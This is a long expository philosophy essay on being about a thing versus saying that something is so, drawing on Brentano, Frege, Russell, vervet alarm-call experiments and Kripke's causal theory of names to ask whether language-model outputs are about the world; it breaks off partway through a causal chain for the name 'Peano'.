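# Propositional and Non-Propositional Intentionality, and Whether the Outputs of AI Systems Are About the World

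## Being about a thing and saying that something is so

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. A belief about the weather, a fear of dogs, a map of Paris and the word "Paris" all have it, but a puddle does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the term from "intention" in the everyday sense of acting on purpose, and connects it with the Latin *tendere* and with a picture of the mind as a bow whose arrows can reach different targets.

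Someone who calls out "Paris!" directs her hearers to a city. Someone who says that Paris is large does this too, but she also says something about the city that can be true or false. Philosophers call what she says a proposition, so they call the directedness of her statement propositional and that of the call non-propositional. The difference has become a practical one with language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. They produce many names and sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether any of these are about the world or only seem to be to readers.

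### Brentano's thesis

Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist, revived the medieval idea of intentionality in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). He held that every mental phenomenon, and no physical one, contains an object. A presentation presents something, a judgement affirms or denies something, and love and hatred each have an object. He described this as both reference to a content and direction toward an object, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether those phrases express two ideas or one.

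If they express two, one can hold that thinking of Paris has only a city as its object, while judging that Paris is large has both a city as its object and a content that could be true. Brentano instead held that a judgement has the same object as a presentation and differs only in accepting or rejecting it, so to judge that there are black swans is to accept black swans. He must then treat judging that Paris is large as accepting a large Paris. Several of his students thought this strained, and one of them, Alexius Meinong, gave judgements their own kind of object.

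In the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about the sentences people use to report mental states. Two of his criteria closely fit the two kinds of directedness. One applies to reports in which a noun phrase names what the mental state is directed at, such as "Ann is looking for Atlantis", which can be true whether or not Atlantis exists. The other applies to reports that have a clause in that position, such as "Ann believes that Atlantis sank", which can be true whether or not it did.

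### Tests for telling them apart

An episode of expression is any datable event in which a sign comes into existence, such as an utterance, a gesture, a cry or a line of text appearing on a screen. Philosophers have mostly drawn the distinction between being about a thing and saying that something is so for states of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* separates the thing a belief is about from what the believer takes to be so of that thing. Someone who thinks that the earth moves has a belief about the earth, and the content of the belief is the proposition that the earth moves. The belief is true if the corresponding state of affairs, the earth's moving, obtains. A state of affairs that obtains is what people ordinarily call a fact. *Propositionalism without propositions, objectualism without objects* (Mendelovici 2018) contrasts propositionalism, the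 view that all intentional states have propositional contents, with objectualism, the view that at least some have only objects, properties or kinds as their contents.

An episode has non-propositional intentionality if it is directed at an object, and propositional intentionality if it is directed at a fact or supposed fact. A teacher calling "Ahmed" from the register is an example of the first, and her later telling a colleague that Ahmed is absent is an example of the second. A belief always has a believer, but extending the distinction from minds to episodes leaves open whether anyone thinks what a text states.

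The quickest test of whether someone has said that something is so is how one would report the episode. "She named Paris" has a noun phrase after the verb, while "she said that Paris is large" has a that-clause. But the grammar can mislead. For example, "she stated Pythagoras's theorem" has a noun phrase, even though she stated that the squares on the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square on the longest.

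A better test is whether the output can be true or false. "Paris" alone is neither. But as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it is true, because the question supplies the rest of the sentence. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) formalizes this with three collections: a language model's outputs, the world *W* that statements are about, and the propositions Pred(*W*) about that world. The output "Paris" has to map to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France before anyone can call it correct. So an output's length does not show which kind of directedness it has.

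An episode without a truth value can still fail. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) counts intentions as non-propositional because people fulfil them or fail to, while beliefs are true or false. That reason seems insufficient, because a that-clause can describe what would fulfil an intention. "That I visit Paris" describes what would fulfil my intention to visit Paris. Similarly, "that you close the door" describes exactly what the command "Close the door" calls for, though the command is not true or false. An episode without a truth value is not a statement, but it may still have propositional content of some other sort.

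Negation is stronger evidence of the difference between naming a thing and saying that something is so. "Paris is not large" contradicts "Paris is large", but "Not Paris" contradicts something only when a hearer supplies a sentence for it to correct, as when someone has just asked where the conference is.

A statement can also serve as a premise, as in this argument: if Paris is large, it needs an underground railway; Paris is large; so it needs an underground railway. Replacing the second premise with the name "Paris" would leave no argument. In the first premise, the words "Paris is large" express a proposition that the speaker has not yet asserted. To assert a proposition is to say that it is so and to be answerable for its truth. An actor's lines and the question "Is Paris large?" also express propositions without asserting them. A text can therefore have propositional intentionality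 without being an assertion.

Naming and reporting also go wrong in different ways. If the teacher means to call Ahmed but calls "Anna", she has picked out the wrong pupil without saying anything false about either of them. If she reports that Ahmed is absent while he sits in the second row, she has the right pupil but her report is false. Captions are harder to classify. "Paris" printed under a photograph of Lyon looks like a misapplied name, yet most readers will take it as a claim that the photograph shows Paris. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars held that labelling a thing is not yet describing it, and on his view the caption needs a good deal of surrounding practice before it amounts to a claim.

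### Why a list of names states nothing

Plato argues in the *Sophist* that a statement is more than a series of names. A visitor from Elea remarks that a string of nouns such as "lion, stag, horse" is not yet discourse, however long the speaker goes on, and neither is a string of verbs such as "walks, runs, sleeps". The smallest sentence is something like "A man learns". The visitor explains that whoever says this "not only names, but he does something" by joining a verb to a noun.

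In remarks 3.14 and following of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein discusses what a speaker does by joining words into a sentence. He held that a sentence consists in its words standing to one another in a determinate way, which makes the sentence itself a fact, and that only facts, not sets of names, can express a sense. Bertrand Russell's introduction to the book illustrates the point with "Plato loves Socrates". The same three words make up "Socrates loves Plato", so a list of them doesn't determine who loves whom. Adding a word for the connection, such as "relation", only makes the list longer. Who loves whom is determined by the placement of "Plato" before "loves" and "Socrates" after it, together with the English convention that this arrangement means the first person named loves the second. On Wittgenstein's account, the fact that the two names are related in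 this way expresses that Plato loves Socrates.

The account also explains why some lists do state things. A reader can learn who came first from three runners' names on a sheet headed "Results". The same names appear on the sign-up sheet, but on the results sheet the organisers use their order to show how the runners placed.

Arranging words is therefore not enough to say that something is so, which raises a problem for sentences produced by machines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses a credit-scoring system called SmartCredit, whose output is "Lucie is high risk". Suppose a theory explains why "Lucie" refers to Lucie and "high risk" refers to a property. We would still need to explain why the output predicates the property of her rather than merely mentioning both. Even if it does predicate, one can doubt that SmartCredit has any commitment to what the output states. The output's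 English grammar will not answer a sceptic, who doubts whether the convention that gives this grammar its role extends to a machine's use of it.

### What a false statement is directed at

If propositional intentionality is directedness at a fact, false statements seem impossible, because there is no fact for them to be directed at. The puzzle goes back to Parmenides, who taught that nobody can speak or think of what is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Method and Metaphysics in Plato's Sophist and Statesman* describes the *Sophist* as arguably solving the resulting problem of false statement. The problem became prominent again around 1900.

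In *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, Bourget and Mendelovici call the position that intentionality is a relation to ordinary objects, facts and other such items the "Naive View". Suppose someone says that Rome is the capital of France. The view works well for Rome and for France, since both exist, but it is hard to find a fact that the whole statement is directed at. If it is the fact that Paris is the capital, the speaker has said the same thing as someone who says that Lyon is, or that Paris is. The fact that Rome is not the capital is a better candidate, but surely "Rome is not the capital of France" is directed at that fact. If there is no fact at all, the statement seems to be directed at nothing, and it becomes hard to see how it differs from "Vienna is the capital of France", or from noise.

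Gottlob Frege, the German logician, answered that a sentence expresses a thought, which many people can grasp and which belongs to no one's mind in particular. False thoughts exist as much as true ones, and in "The Thought" (1918) he defined a fact as a thought that is true. So the speaker has expressed a thought, and the only problem is that it is false. This explains how a hearer can understand the sentence before finding out whether it is true. The answer has two drawbacks. It requires abstract objects, so Bourget and Mendelovici would classify it under their "Abstract Contents View", and it leaves the city itself out of the thought. Frege wrote to Russell in 1904 that Mont Blanc with its snowfields is not part of the thought that it is more than 4,000 metres high. The thought instead contains a way of presenting the mountain. Russell replied that the mountain itself, snowfields and all,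 is part of what the speaker asserts.

Meinong, in *On Assumptions* (1902), gave statements a special class of object that he called objectives. The objective of the statement "Rome is the capital of France" is Rome's being the capital of France. Objectives do not exist in the way cities do. Those of true statements subsist, while those of false statements have no being at all. Someone who says that Rome is the capital of France is therefore directed at something specific that is not the case. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, uses similar wording when he describes beliefs and desires as directed to some state of affairs, "actual or non-actual". This wording is convenient, but taken literally, it implies that a person can stand in a relation to something with no being of any kind. Meinong accepted that consequence, but most later philosophers have not.

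In the early 1900s Russell accepted propositions that had mountains and people as parts, and he wrote that some propositions are true and some false just as some roses are red and some white. He later found it incredible that the world should contain objective falsehoods, and from 1910 he denied that a judgement has a single object, so a false judgement did not need a false entity as its object. On this view, someone who judges that Rome is the capital of France stands in one relation to three things that all exist: Rome, France and the relation of being a capital. The judgement would be true if the three also formed a complex among themselves, but it is false because they do not.

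An obvious worry is that this theory has the same problem as the list of names. The judgement that Rome is the capital of France has the same ingredients as the judgement that France is the capital of Rome, so Russell needed something to fix their order. Wittgenstein raised the related objection that the theory allows a person to judge nonsense, such as that the table penholders the book. Russell gave up the theory before the end of the decade.

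In his 1918 lectures on logical atomism, Russell took a different view, which he credited to Wittgenstein. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises it as the view that sentences are complexes that express facts about the world. To account for falsehood, Russell added that a sentence does not name a fact. Two propositions correspond to each fact, one true and one false. The fact that Rome is not the capital of France, for example, makes "Rome is not the capital" true and "Rome is the capital" false. A sentence can therefore relate to a fact in two opposite ways, whereas a name can only name something or fail to. This is perhaps the clearest statement of how saying differs from naming. However, it requires negative facts, and Russell recalled that he nearly caused a riot when he argued for them at Harvard.

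None of these answers has won general agreement, and the phrase "fact or supposed fact" does not presuppose any of them. It is enough here that a statement has a truth condition, a way things must be for it to be true. "Rome is the capital of France" has one, and anybody who knows English can state it without deciding whether states of affairs that do not obtain have some kind of being. A false statement therefore has propositional intentionality as fully as a true one. A chatbot's error is not evidence that its answer was about nothing, and if anything it suggests the opposite, since a string of characters with no truth condition could not be wrong.

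### Where the directedness comes from

If an episode has one of the two kinds of directedness, that directedness may be original or derived. It is original if the episode has it in its own right, and derived if it comes from makers, speakers or readers. A road map, for example, is about roads because people drew it and use it that way. Chisholm thought that language gets all its aboutness from thought. On his view, thoughts would be about things even if there were no language, but if thoughts were not about anything, nothing else would be either. Sellars, who debated this with him in letters, agreed that speech expresses thoughts but held that people form the concept of a thought's being about something by modelling it on meaningful speech.

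Derived intentionality is real. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler describes his thermostat, which reads "The temperature is 70.3 F." The thermostat has no intentions, but he holds that it displays a truth, because its designers made it to do so and it is working as they intended. He extends this to ChatGPT. He contrasts these cases with the Old Man of the Mountain, a rock formation in New Hampshire that the statesman Daniel Webster interpreted as a sculpture by God with a message for humanity. People can read a message into the rock, but it was not formed for a purpose that would make the message true or false. Wheeler accepts that the same would apply to an accidental duplicate of a language model that nobody had designed or trained on human writing.

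Whether the intentionality belongs to an output or to the system that produced it is a separate question, and people often confuse the two. The British philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what words mean in a language from what a speaker means by them. Words have their linguistic meaning by convention, whoever produces them. Speaker meaning, on Grice's 1957 analysis, requires a speaker who intends to produce some response in a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that intention. John Searle later imagined an American soldier, captured by Italian troops in the Second World War, who recites the one line of German he remembers from school, hoping they will take him for a German. The line, from Goethe, asks whether the hearer knows the land where the lemon trees bloom, but the soldier means by it that he is a German soldier.

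Chatbots raise the possibility of linguistic meaning without speaker meaning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) starts from the chatbot Claude's output "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and asks whether it is an English sentence with its standard meaning or only a string of characters that looks like one. On fairly orthodox assumptions, producing meaningful language requires communicative intentions, so if chatbots have none, their output means nothing. Earlier defenders of chatbot meaning responded by calling for radical revisions in the philosophy of language. The paper instead stresses how far questions about the language are independent of questions about the system.

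Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, gives a reason to expect such a gap. Linguistic intentionality depends on a language that already exists, while mental intentionality need not, so linguistic intentionality demands less of whatever produces it. This claim is only about outputs, and Grindrod thinks a full defence of it needs much more work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even if the claim is correct, it gives no grounds for attributing mental properties to the systems. That seems right, but showing that a model has no beliefs would not by itself show that its sentences mean nothing.

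### How a language model produces text

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe how a language model produces text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers. Each layer of the network then adjusts these numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so that the numbers for "it", for example, come to reflect which earlier noun "it" stands for. The network then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process on the longer text. The probabilities come from training. Developers first have the network predict the next token across a very large amount of human writing and code, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights after each batch of errors. They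 then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's rankings of its responses, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that predicting tokens is *all* a model does, because the objective a system was trained on does not fully describe what the system has learned to do.

### Four questions for each case

Nothing in that description settles whether the resulting text is about anything. The cases range from an animal's cry to a program's report on its own work, and the same four questions apply to each:

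1. What thing is it about?
2. What does it say of it?
3. What would make it wrong?
4. Does its directedness belong to the system, to the language, or only to the reader?

A noun phrase identifies what an episode is about, and a that-clause also identifies what the episode states about that object. If only the first can be identified, the episode is directed at an object but states nothing about it.

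The third question is a check on the first two, because there is little reason to speak of aboutness if nothing could count as a mistake. Philosophers often illustrate this with a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at bees. Millière and Buckner observe that if the frog's neural state represents whatever sets it off, then it represents flies-or-bees and can never be wrong. To allow for error, a theory has to explain what the state is *supposed* to respond to, usually by appealing to a history of selection, by evolution or, for a network, by training. It also matters whether a mistake is one of naming (picking out the wrong thing) or stating (saying something untrue of the right thing).

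Each answer to the fourth question has defenders. The first is that the directedness is in the system, so that something inside it is about the world however readers interpret the output. The second, which Grindrod argues for, is that the directedness is in the language. The third is that it comes only from readers. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe that users play, and that people can still learn about the world by playing it. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, traces the apparent meaning of the outputs to projection by the people who interpret them. The third answer rules out the other two, but those two are compatible with each other, since a person who sincerely says that Paris is large has a thought about Paris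 and also utters words that are about Paris in English.

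## An animal's alarm call: a sign about something without a statement?

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators, including one for leopards. The calls have no grammar. No part of the leopard call stands for the leopard while another part describes what the leopard is doing, and a vervet cannot negate the call or use it as a premise. But the call does seem to be connected to leopards in particular. If it is about leopards, it appears to be directed at a thing without making a statement about it.

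### The playback experiments

In the 1960s Thomas Struhsaker noticed that vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya, had distinct calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. After a leopard call other vervets ran up trees, after an eagle call they looked up or ran into bushes, and after a snake call they looked at the ground around them. But they might have been reacting to the predator, which they could have seen for themselves, rather than to the call. For *Monkey Responses to Three Different Alarm Calls* (1980), Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler therefore played recordings of the calls when no predator was around.

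They followed three groups of vervets for 14 months. For each trial they hid a loudspeaker, played one call, and filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before it and ten seconds after. They ran 88 trials. These are the results for monkeys on the ground:

| Call played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
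| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

A trial counts in a column if at least one monkey spent longer on that behavior after the call than before it. Even by this generous measure, leopard calls sent monkeys into trees in fewer than half the trials. Responses to the calls still differed clearly, particularly for snake calls. When monkeys were already in trees, eagle calls drove at least one of them out in 5 of 17 trials, and leopard calls never did.

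The monkeys responded according to the type of call, even when the team played long and short versions of each call and, in one set of trials, evened out the loudness. This was evidence against the view, held by many scientists at the time, that an animal's call showed only how agitated the caller was. If that view were right, the length and loudness of a call should have mattered more than its type.

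The researchers also found that adults gave 64% of their well-documented alarms in response to leopards, martial eagles, pythons and baboons. Infants were much less selective, and gave alarms at warthogs, pigeons and even falling leaves. We naturally call it a mistake when an infant gives an eagle alarm at a leaf, but what went wrong depends on what the call means. The infant may have misnamed the leaf, made a false report or merely taken fright without reason.

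### What later studies changed

Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler concluded that the monkeys behaved as though each call designated a different object or event. Later researchers called such signals functionally referential, meaning that a particular kind of thing sets off the call and that hearers respond to the call as they would to the thing, even without other clues. The term leaves open what, if anything, the caller has in mind.

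It is now doubtful whether most vervet calls meet even this definition. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, measured the sounds of the calls in *Vervets revisited* (2015). A statistical procedure matched 98.7% of the females' alarm calls to the right kind of predator, but it classified only 71.4% of calls correctly once the team added the similar calls that vervets make in fights. Females also give the "chutter", the call for snakes, in clashes with other groups, and they sometimes give the eagle call in fights within their own. Only the "chirp", the females' leopard call, was clearly specific enough, though vervets also chirp at lions and cheetahs.

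Hearers' responses have also turned out to be less consistent. *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops to terrestrial and aerial predator alarm calls* (Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett, 2014) describes how two wild groups reacted to real predators and to recordings. Most often the monkeys just looked towards the sound. When they took evasive action, it was as likely to suit the wrong predator as the right one. The researchers think that large groups and distant callers may partly explain this.

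Vervets may look before they flee partly because the same sound can have several causes. In South Africa, male vervets bark at predators on the ground and also during fights between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played barks to eight females, once while their group was fighting its neighbours some distance away and once when all was quiet. The females looked towards the loudspeaker for longer when all was quiet. It made no detectable difference whether the male had originally barked at a predator or at a rival group, and no female ran for a tree in any of the 16 trials. The experiment was small and used only two recordings from one male. The team also describes a fight between two groups during which a jackal crept up on a monkey that was taking no part. Monkeys at the front saw the jackal and barked,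 but the monkey in danger hardly reacted, presumably because it took the barks to be part of the fight. It escaped into a tree only when it saw the jackal for itself.

The calls also seem to be largely innate. In *Nonhuman Primate Alarm Calls Then and Now*, Fischer (2020) reports that her team flew a drone over green monkeys, West African relatives of the vervet. The monkeys had never seen a drone, yet they produced calls very like the vervets' eagle alarm rather than inventing a new one. Their responses to sounds, by contrast, are flexible. After seeing the drone, they had learned what its hum meant and scanned the sky when they heard a recording of it.

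Some recent work still fits the 1980 interpretation. *Evidence for Semantic Communication in Alarm Calls of Wild Sichuan Snub-Nosed Monkeys* reports a playback experiment in which hearers looked and moved in ways that suited the type of predator. So hearers can learn from alarm calls, but vervet calls are less closely tied to particular predators than the textbook account implies.

### Four ways to interpret one call

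Suppose a female vervet sees a leopard and chirps, and the others run up a tree. The evidence linking a call to one kind of predator is best in this case, but there are still at least four accounts of what the chirp means.

The simplest interpretation is that the chirp is a name for leopards, but vervets do not seem to use it as people use a name. When a person shouts "Leopard!", we take her to be warning us that a leopard is near because we can easily supply the rest of the sentence. Vervets have no sentences. Arnold and Bar-On (2020) also point out in *Primate Pragmatics, Expressive Behavior and the Evolution of Language* that the word "leopard" refers to leopards even when there are none around. People can ask whether there are leopards in Kenya, or promise a child that there are none under the bed. If a vervet chirps at a warthog, we cannot tell from its behaviour whether it has used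 the wrong name for the warthog or wrongly announced a leopard.

Another possibility is that the chirp means that a predator is near. Fischer accepts this only in the sense in which smoke means fire, which Grice called natural meaning. Smoke is evidence of fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not a false statement about fire. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, gives the calls truth conditions. For him, a call is true when the response it prompts would help the hearers survive. The leopard call is therefore false when there is only a warthog, which explains how a caller can be wrong.

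Papineau's proposal makes the content of the call depend on the response to it. Running up a tree is useful against predators other than leopards, so the call would seem to mean that some such predator is near. If the usual response is only to look towards the caller, as Ducheminsky and colleagues found, the content is vaguer still. The proposal also gives the call a truth condition without dividing the call into a part that names a thing and a part that says something about it. The call would then be like "It is raining", which is true or false although "it" does not name anything. This is almost the reverse of the original reason for interest in the call, which was that it seemed to be about something without making a statement.

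The American philosopher Ruth Millikan thinks that some signs both report and direct. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), she names them after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. Her main example is a hen's food call. Hens still make the call because it has brought chicks to food, so in her theory bringing chicks to food is its function. The call therefore directs the chicks to come and eat. But it can bring them to food only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes food as being there.

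Millikan denies that this is simply a description added to a command. The call sends a chick straight to the food. The chick doesn't first have to form the belief that food is nearby, recall that it wants to eat, and work out that it should go. An animal must be able to combine a pure description with its goals, or a pure command with information about its situation, in order to use it. So a sign with both roles requires less of its user than a pure description or a pure command does.

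Millikan lists the predator calls of vervets among her probable examples of signs that both report and command. The leopard call would then mean both that a leopard is here and that hearers should climb, and it could fail by being false or by going unheeded. This would explain why, as Arnold and Bar-On stress, it is extremely hard to find out by experiment whether the call means "leopard", tells hearers to climb, or shows a kind of arousal that leopards cause. If Millikan is right, nobody needs to choose between the first two.

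However, vervets fit her account less well than chicks do. A monkey that is already in a tree cannot obey a command to climb into one, and females who know of a fight nearby pay less attention to a bark. If hearers consider such things before they act, the call does not send them straight to a tree, and it begins to look more like ordinary information. Leopards also hear the calls, which complicates the matter further. For *Vervet monkey alarm calls to leopards function as a predator deterrent*, Isbell and Bidner (2016) put GPS collars on vervets and leopards in Laikipia, Kenya. Leopards within 200 metres quickly moved away after the vervets called, but kept moving forward when the vervets were silent. If vervets call partly because this has driven leopards off, the chirp may be directed *to* a leopard as well as being about one, and "climb" is only part of the directive.

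Dorit Bar-On starts instead from what the caller feels. In *Expression and Meaning*, she distinguishes two things we call expression. A woman who hugs a friend expresses her joy. The sentence "It's great to see you" expresses a proposition, whoever utters it. If the woman says this as she hugs her friend, she expresses her joy with a sentence that expresses a proposition. In Bar-On's view, an animal that gives an alarm call expresses a state of mind, but the call does not express a proposition.

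An alarm call can be about something without stating anything, because it expresses fear, fear has an object, and behaviour can show what that object is. In Bar-On's example, a small child reaches for a teddy bear, and we see what she wants by following the direction of her arm, although no part of the arm stands for the bear. Similarly, Arnold and Bar-On suggest that an alarm call shows fear of a certain type of predator, and that the caller's gaze can indicate a particular one. The caller need not intend to inform anyone, and hearers need not work out any such intention. So a young animal that calls at a falling leaf is afraid of something harmless, but its call shows that fear accurately and says nothing false.

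The overlap between alarm calls and fighting calls fits this account quite well. Price and colleagues suggest that snakes and rival groups may both put a vervet in a state of aversion mixed with aggression, and that the chutter reflects this state. If so, the sound does not show what the caller is averse to, and hearers have to work that out from the caller's posture or from what else is happening.

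There is a little evidence about whether hearers of an alarm call pick up the caller's fear or the thing it fears. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* (Lahiff, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use symbols for words. In each trial, he heard another bonobo's call and then chose one of three symbols. After alarm calls, he chose "scare" and "snake" more often than chance when each was offered. The other two symbols were unrelated, such as "balloon" or "tickle", so he never had to choose between "scare" and "snake". His choice of "snake" also doesn't show whether he merely thought of a snake or thought that one was nearby. The results come from a single animal with a very unusual upbringing.

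For Bar-On, the chirp gets its directedness from the caller's fear, while for Papineau and Millikan it comes from what such calls have done in the past. On both views, the directedness does not depend on human interpreters, and it does not depend on convention either if the green monkeys' response to the drone is a good guide. Bar-On's view seems to fit the evidence best, because it does not require the sound to identify a predator by itself. But on that view, the chirp is an example of aboutness without a proposition only if a monkey can fear a leopard without fearing or believing that anything is so. Propositionalists deny that any creature can do this.

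### Seeking a lion and fearing one

Propositionalists think that when we report a mental state with a noun phrase, we could in principle report it more fully with a that-clause. Their best-known example comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine. In "Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes" (1956) he discussed Ernest, a sportsman who is hunting lions in Africa. Ernest might be after a particular lion, such as one that has escaped from a circus, or he might be happy with any lion. Quine explained the difference by replacing "hunts" with "strives that he finds". If ∃x means "there is something, x, such that", the two possibilities are:

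- ∃x (x is a lion and Ernest strives that Ernest finds x)
- Ernest strives that ∃x (x is a lion and Ernest finds x)

On the first reading, there is a certain lion that Ernest hopes to find. On the second, he is trying to make it the case that he finds some lion or other. This paraphrase explains the ambiguity and how someone can hunt unicorns, since the second reading could be true of unicorns even though there are none. It also specifies what would count as success.

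Richard Larson, Marcel den Dikken and Peter Ludlow argued that verbs like "want" and "need" are followed by a clause that speakers do not fully pronounce. Some of the evidence comes from time phrases. In "On Monday Ann wanted a car by Friday", the wanting happened on Monday, so "by Friday" must refer to when she was to *have* the car. The sentence therefore seems to contain a silent "to have". By contrast, "On Monday Ann washed a car by Friday" makes no sense. The evidence is weaker for seeking, since "On Monday Ann was looking for a car by Friday" also sounds wrong.

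Even Quine's paraphrase needs some care. Someone who spends the winter learning to track so that he will find a lion next summer is already trying to bring it about that he finds a lion, but he is not yet seeking one. A propositionalist can reply that seeking is trying to find something by searching for it now, which sounds right, but "searching for" is another way of saying "seeking".

Fear is much harder to paraphrase. Suppose that Ernest finds his lion and is afraid of it. Being afraid of it differs from fearing that it will hurt him. A keeper lifting a sick lion may fear that it will hurt her by collapsing on her, yet not be afraid of the lion. A visitor to the zoo may be terrified of a lion behind thick glass while sure that it cannot reach him, so he seems to be afraid of the lion without fearing that it will hurt him. The propositionalist could insist that the visitor is not really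 sure, or could try another proposition, such as that the lion is dangerous. But a man who has just bought a lion for his circus may fear that it is dangerous, because he would then have to send it back, without yet being afraid of the lion.

Love is at least as hard to paraphrase. If Ann loves Ben, she presumably wants him to do well, but she may want this for a stranger too. In "Against Propositionalism" (2007), Michelle Montague adds the examples of adoring New York, missing Athens and mourning a brother. She argues that these are attitudes to a city or a person, as they seem to be. Alex Grzankowski goes further in "Not All Attitudes Are Propositional" (2015), arguing that two people could have all the same propositional attitudes and still differ in what they like. If that is possible, even a very long list of beliefs and desires would not be enough to say what liking someone is.

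Neil Sinhababu's "Advantages of Propositionalism" (2015) replied that propositional contents better explain what people do. The same applies to monkeys. "It fears that the leopard will catch it on the ground" explains why a vervet climbs a tree rather than diving into a bush, but "it fears the leopard" does not. This is good reason to think that a frightened monkey has *some* state with a propositional content. But the objectualist can agree and say that the monkey fears the leopard and also expects it to attack from the ground.

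*Non-Propositional Intentionality* (2018), edited by Grzankowski and Montague, contains work from both sides, including the paper by Larson and his co-authors. In another chapter, Uriah Kriegel reverses the usual reduction and argues, much as Brentano did, that believing that there are lions is fundamentally believing in lions. The propositionalists seem to be right about wanting and nearly right about seeking, but nobody has produced the convincing paraphrases of fear and love that a theory of *all* intentionality needs.

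If propositionalism is true, a vervet that fears a leopard must fear that something is so, and its call expresses a state with propositional content. The call also could not be just a name. A propositionalist can allow that the word "leopard" is about leopards, because it contributes to sentences such as "A leopard is near", but the call does not contribute to any sentences. It must therefore either have a complete content of its own, as a report or a command does, or get one from the caller's fear. Otherwise it is about nothing and is only a symptom, like a sneeze.

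If the objectualists are right, a call can be about a leopard without having a proposition as its content. But something must still connect the call with leopards rather than with danger in general. The evidence for such a connection is reasonably good for the females' chirp, although the chirp may also be connected with lions and cheetahs. The evidence is poor for the chutter, because a vervet may chutter at a python or at neighbouring vervets, and the sound by itself is not about either.

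## A person's name in a chatbot's answer: whether generated names refer

People's names are the clearest examples of signs directed at one particular thing, and chatbots produce them constantly. If a user asks which Italian mathematician is best known for his axioms of arithmetic, a chatbot will probably output "Giuseppe Peano", the name of a real man who taught in Turin and died in 1932. When a person writes "Peano", most philosophers would say that the word refers to him, meaning that it stands for him and nobody else. They disagree about whether the name also refers to him in the chatbot's output or only seems to readers to do so.

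### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known reason for doubt in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land and knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well, but when the other islander reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

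Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects form to what a speaker wants to communicate, usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only form, so it may learn that "coconut" appears in similar contexts to "mango", but it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. In their view, a language model is in the same position because its training text is also only form.

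The bear example is no longer a good test, because chatbots now give fairly sensible advice about emergencies that nobody has described before. The coconut example is harder to dismiss. Many chatbots can take pictures as input, but the dispute is mostly about models that have received only text. If the names those models produce refer, there is no special reason to doubt that names produced by models that also take pictures refer too.

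In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch points out that the octopus argument relies on the demanding condition that anyone who uses a word must be able to distinguish what it refers to from other things. Philosophers once accepted a similar condition for names, but many have since given it up.

### The causal theory of names

On the usual reading of Frege and Russell, users of a name associate it with a description, and the name refers to whatever uniquely fits that description. Searle later loosened this to require only that the bearer fit most of a cluster of descriptions.

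The American philosopher Saul Kripke attacked both versions in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and one of his examples was Peano. Many people believe only that Peano discovered the axioms of arithmetic, but the German mathematician Richard Dedekind had discovered them earlier. If "Peano" meant "the discoverer of the axioms", anyone who said that Peano was Italian would be saying, falsely, that Dedekind was. Surely these people are talking about Peano and are only mistaken about what he did. Koch gives a similar example. Martha has lived for years on a remote island and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. Her only belief about Obama is false, yet when she asks whether he is still alive, she is asking about Obama.

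Kripke suggested that names refer through their history. Someone first gives a thing its name, either in its presence or by describing it. Other people learn the name from those who already use it and pass it on, forming a chain. A man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the market place can refer to Feynman even if he has forgotten where he heard the name and couldn't tell Feynman from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. Kripke added that whoever picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears of Napoleon and names his pet aardvark "Napoleon", he starts a new chain.

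The history of one name, from its bearer to a chatbot's output, might go like this:

1. In 1858 a couple living near Cuneo in Piedmont named their baby Giuseppe, and he took their surname, Peano.
2. Relatives, pupils and colleagues called him by this name. Russell, who met him in Paris in 1900, went on to write about him.
3. Readers who had never met Peano used his name in lectures, textbooks and web pages.
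4. Developers copied some of these pages into a language model's training data, and training made the tokens that spell "Peano" probable after suitable text.
5. A user asked about the axioms of arithmetic, and the program picked those tokens.

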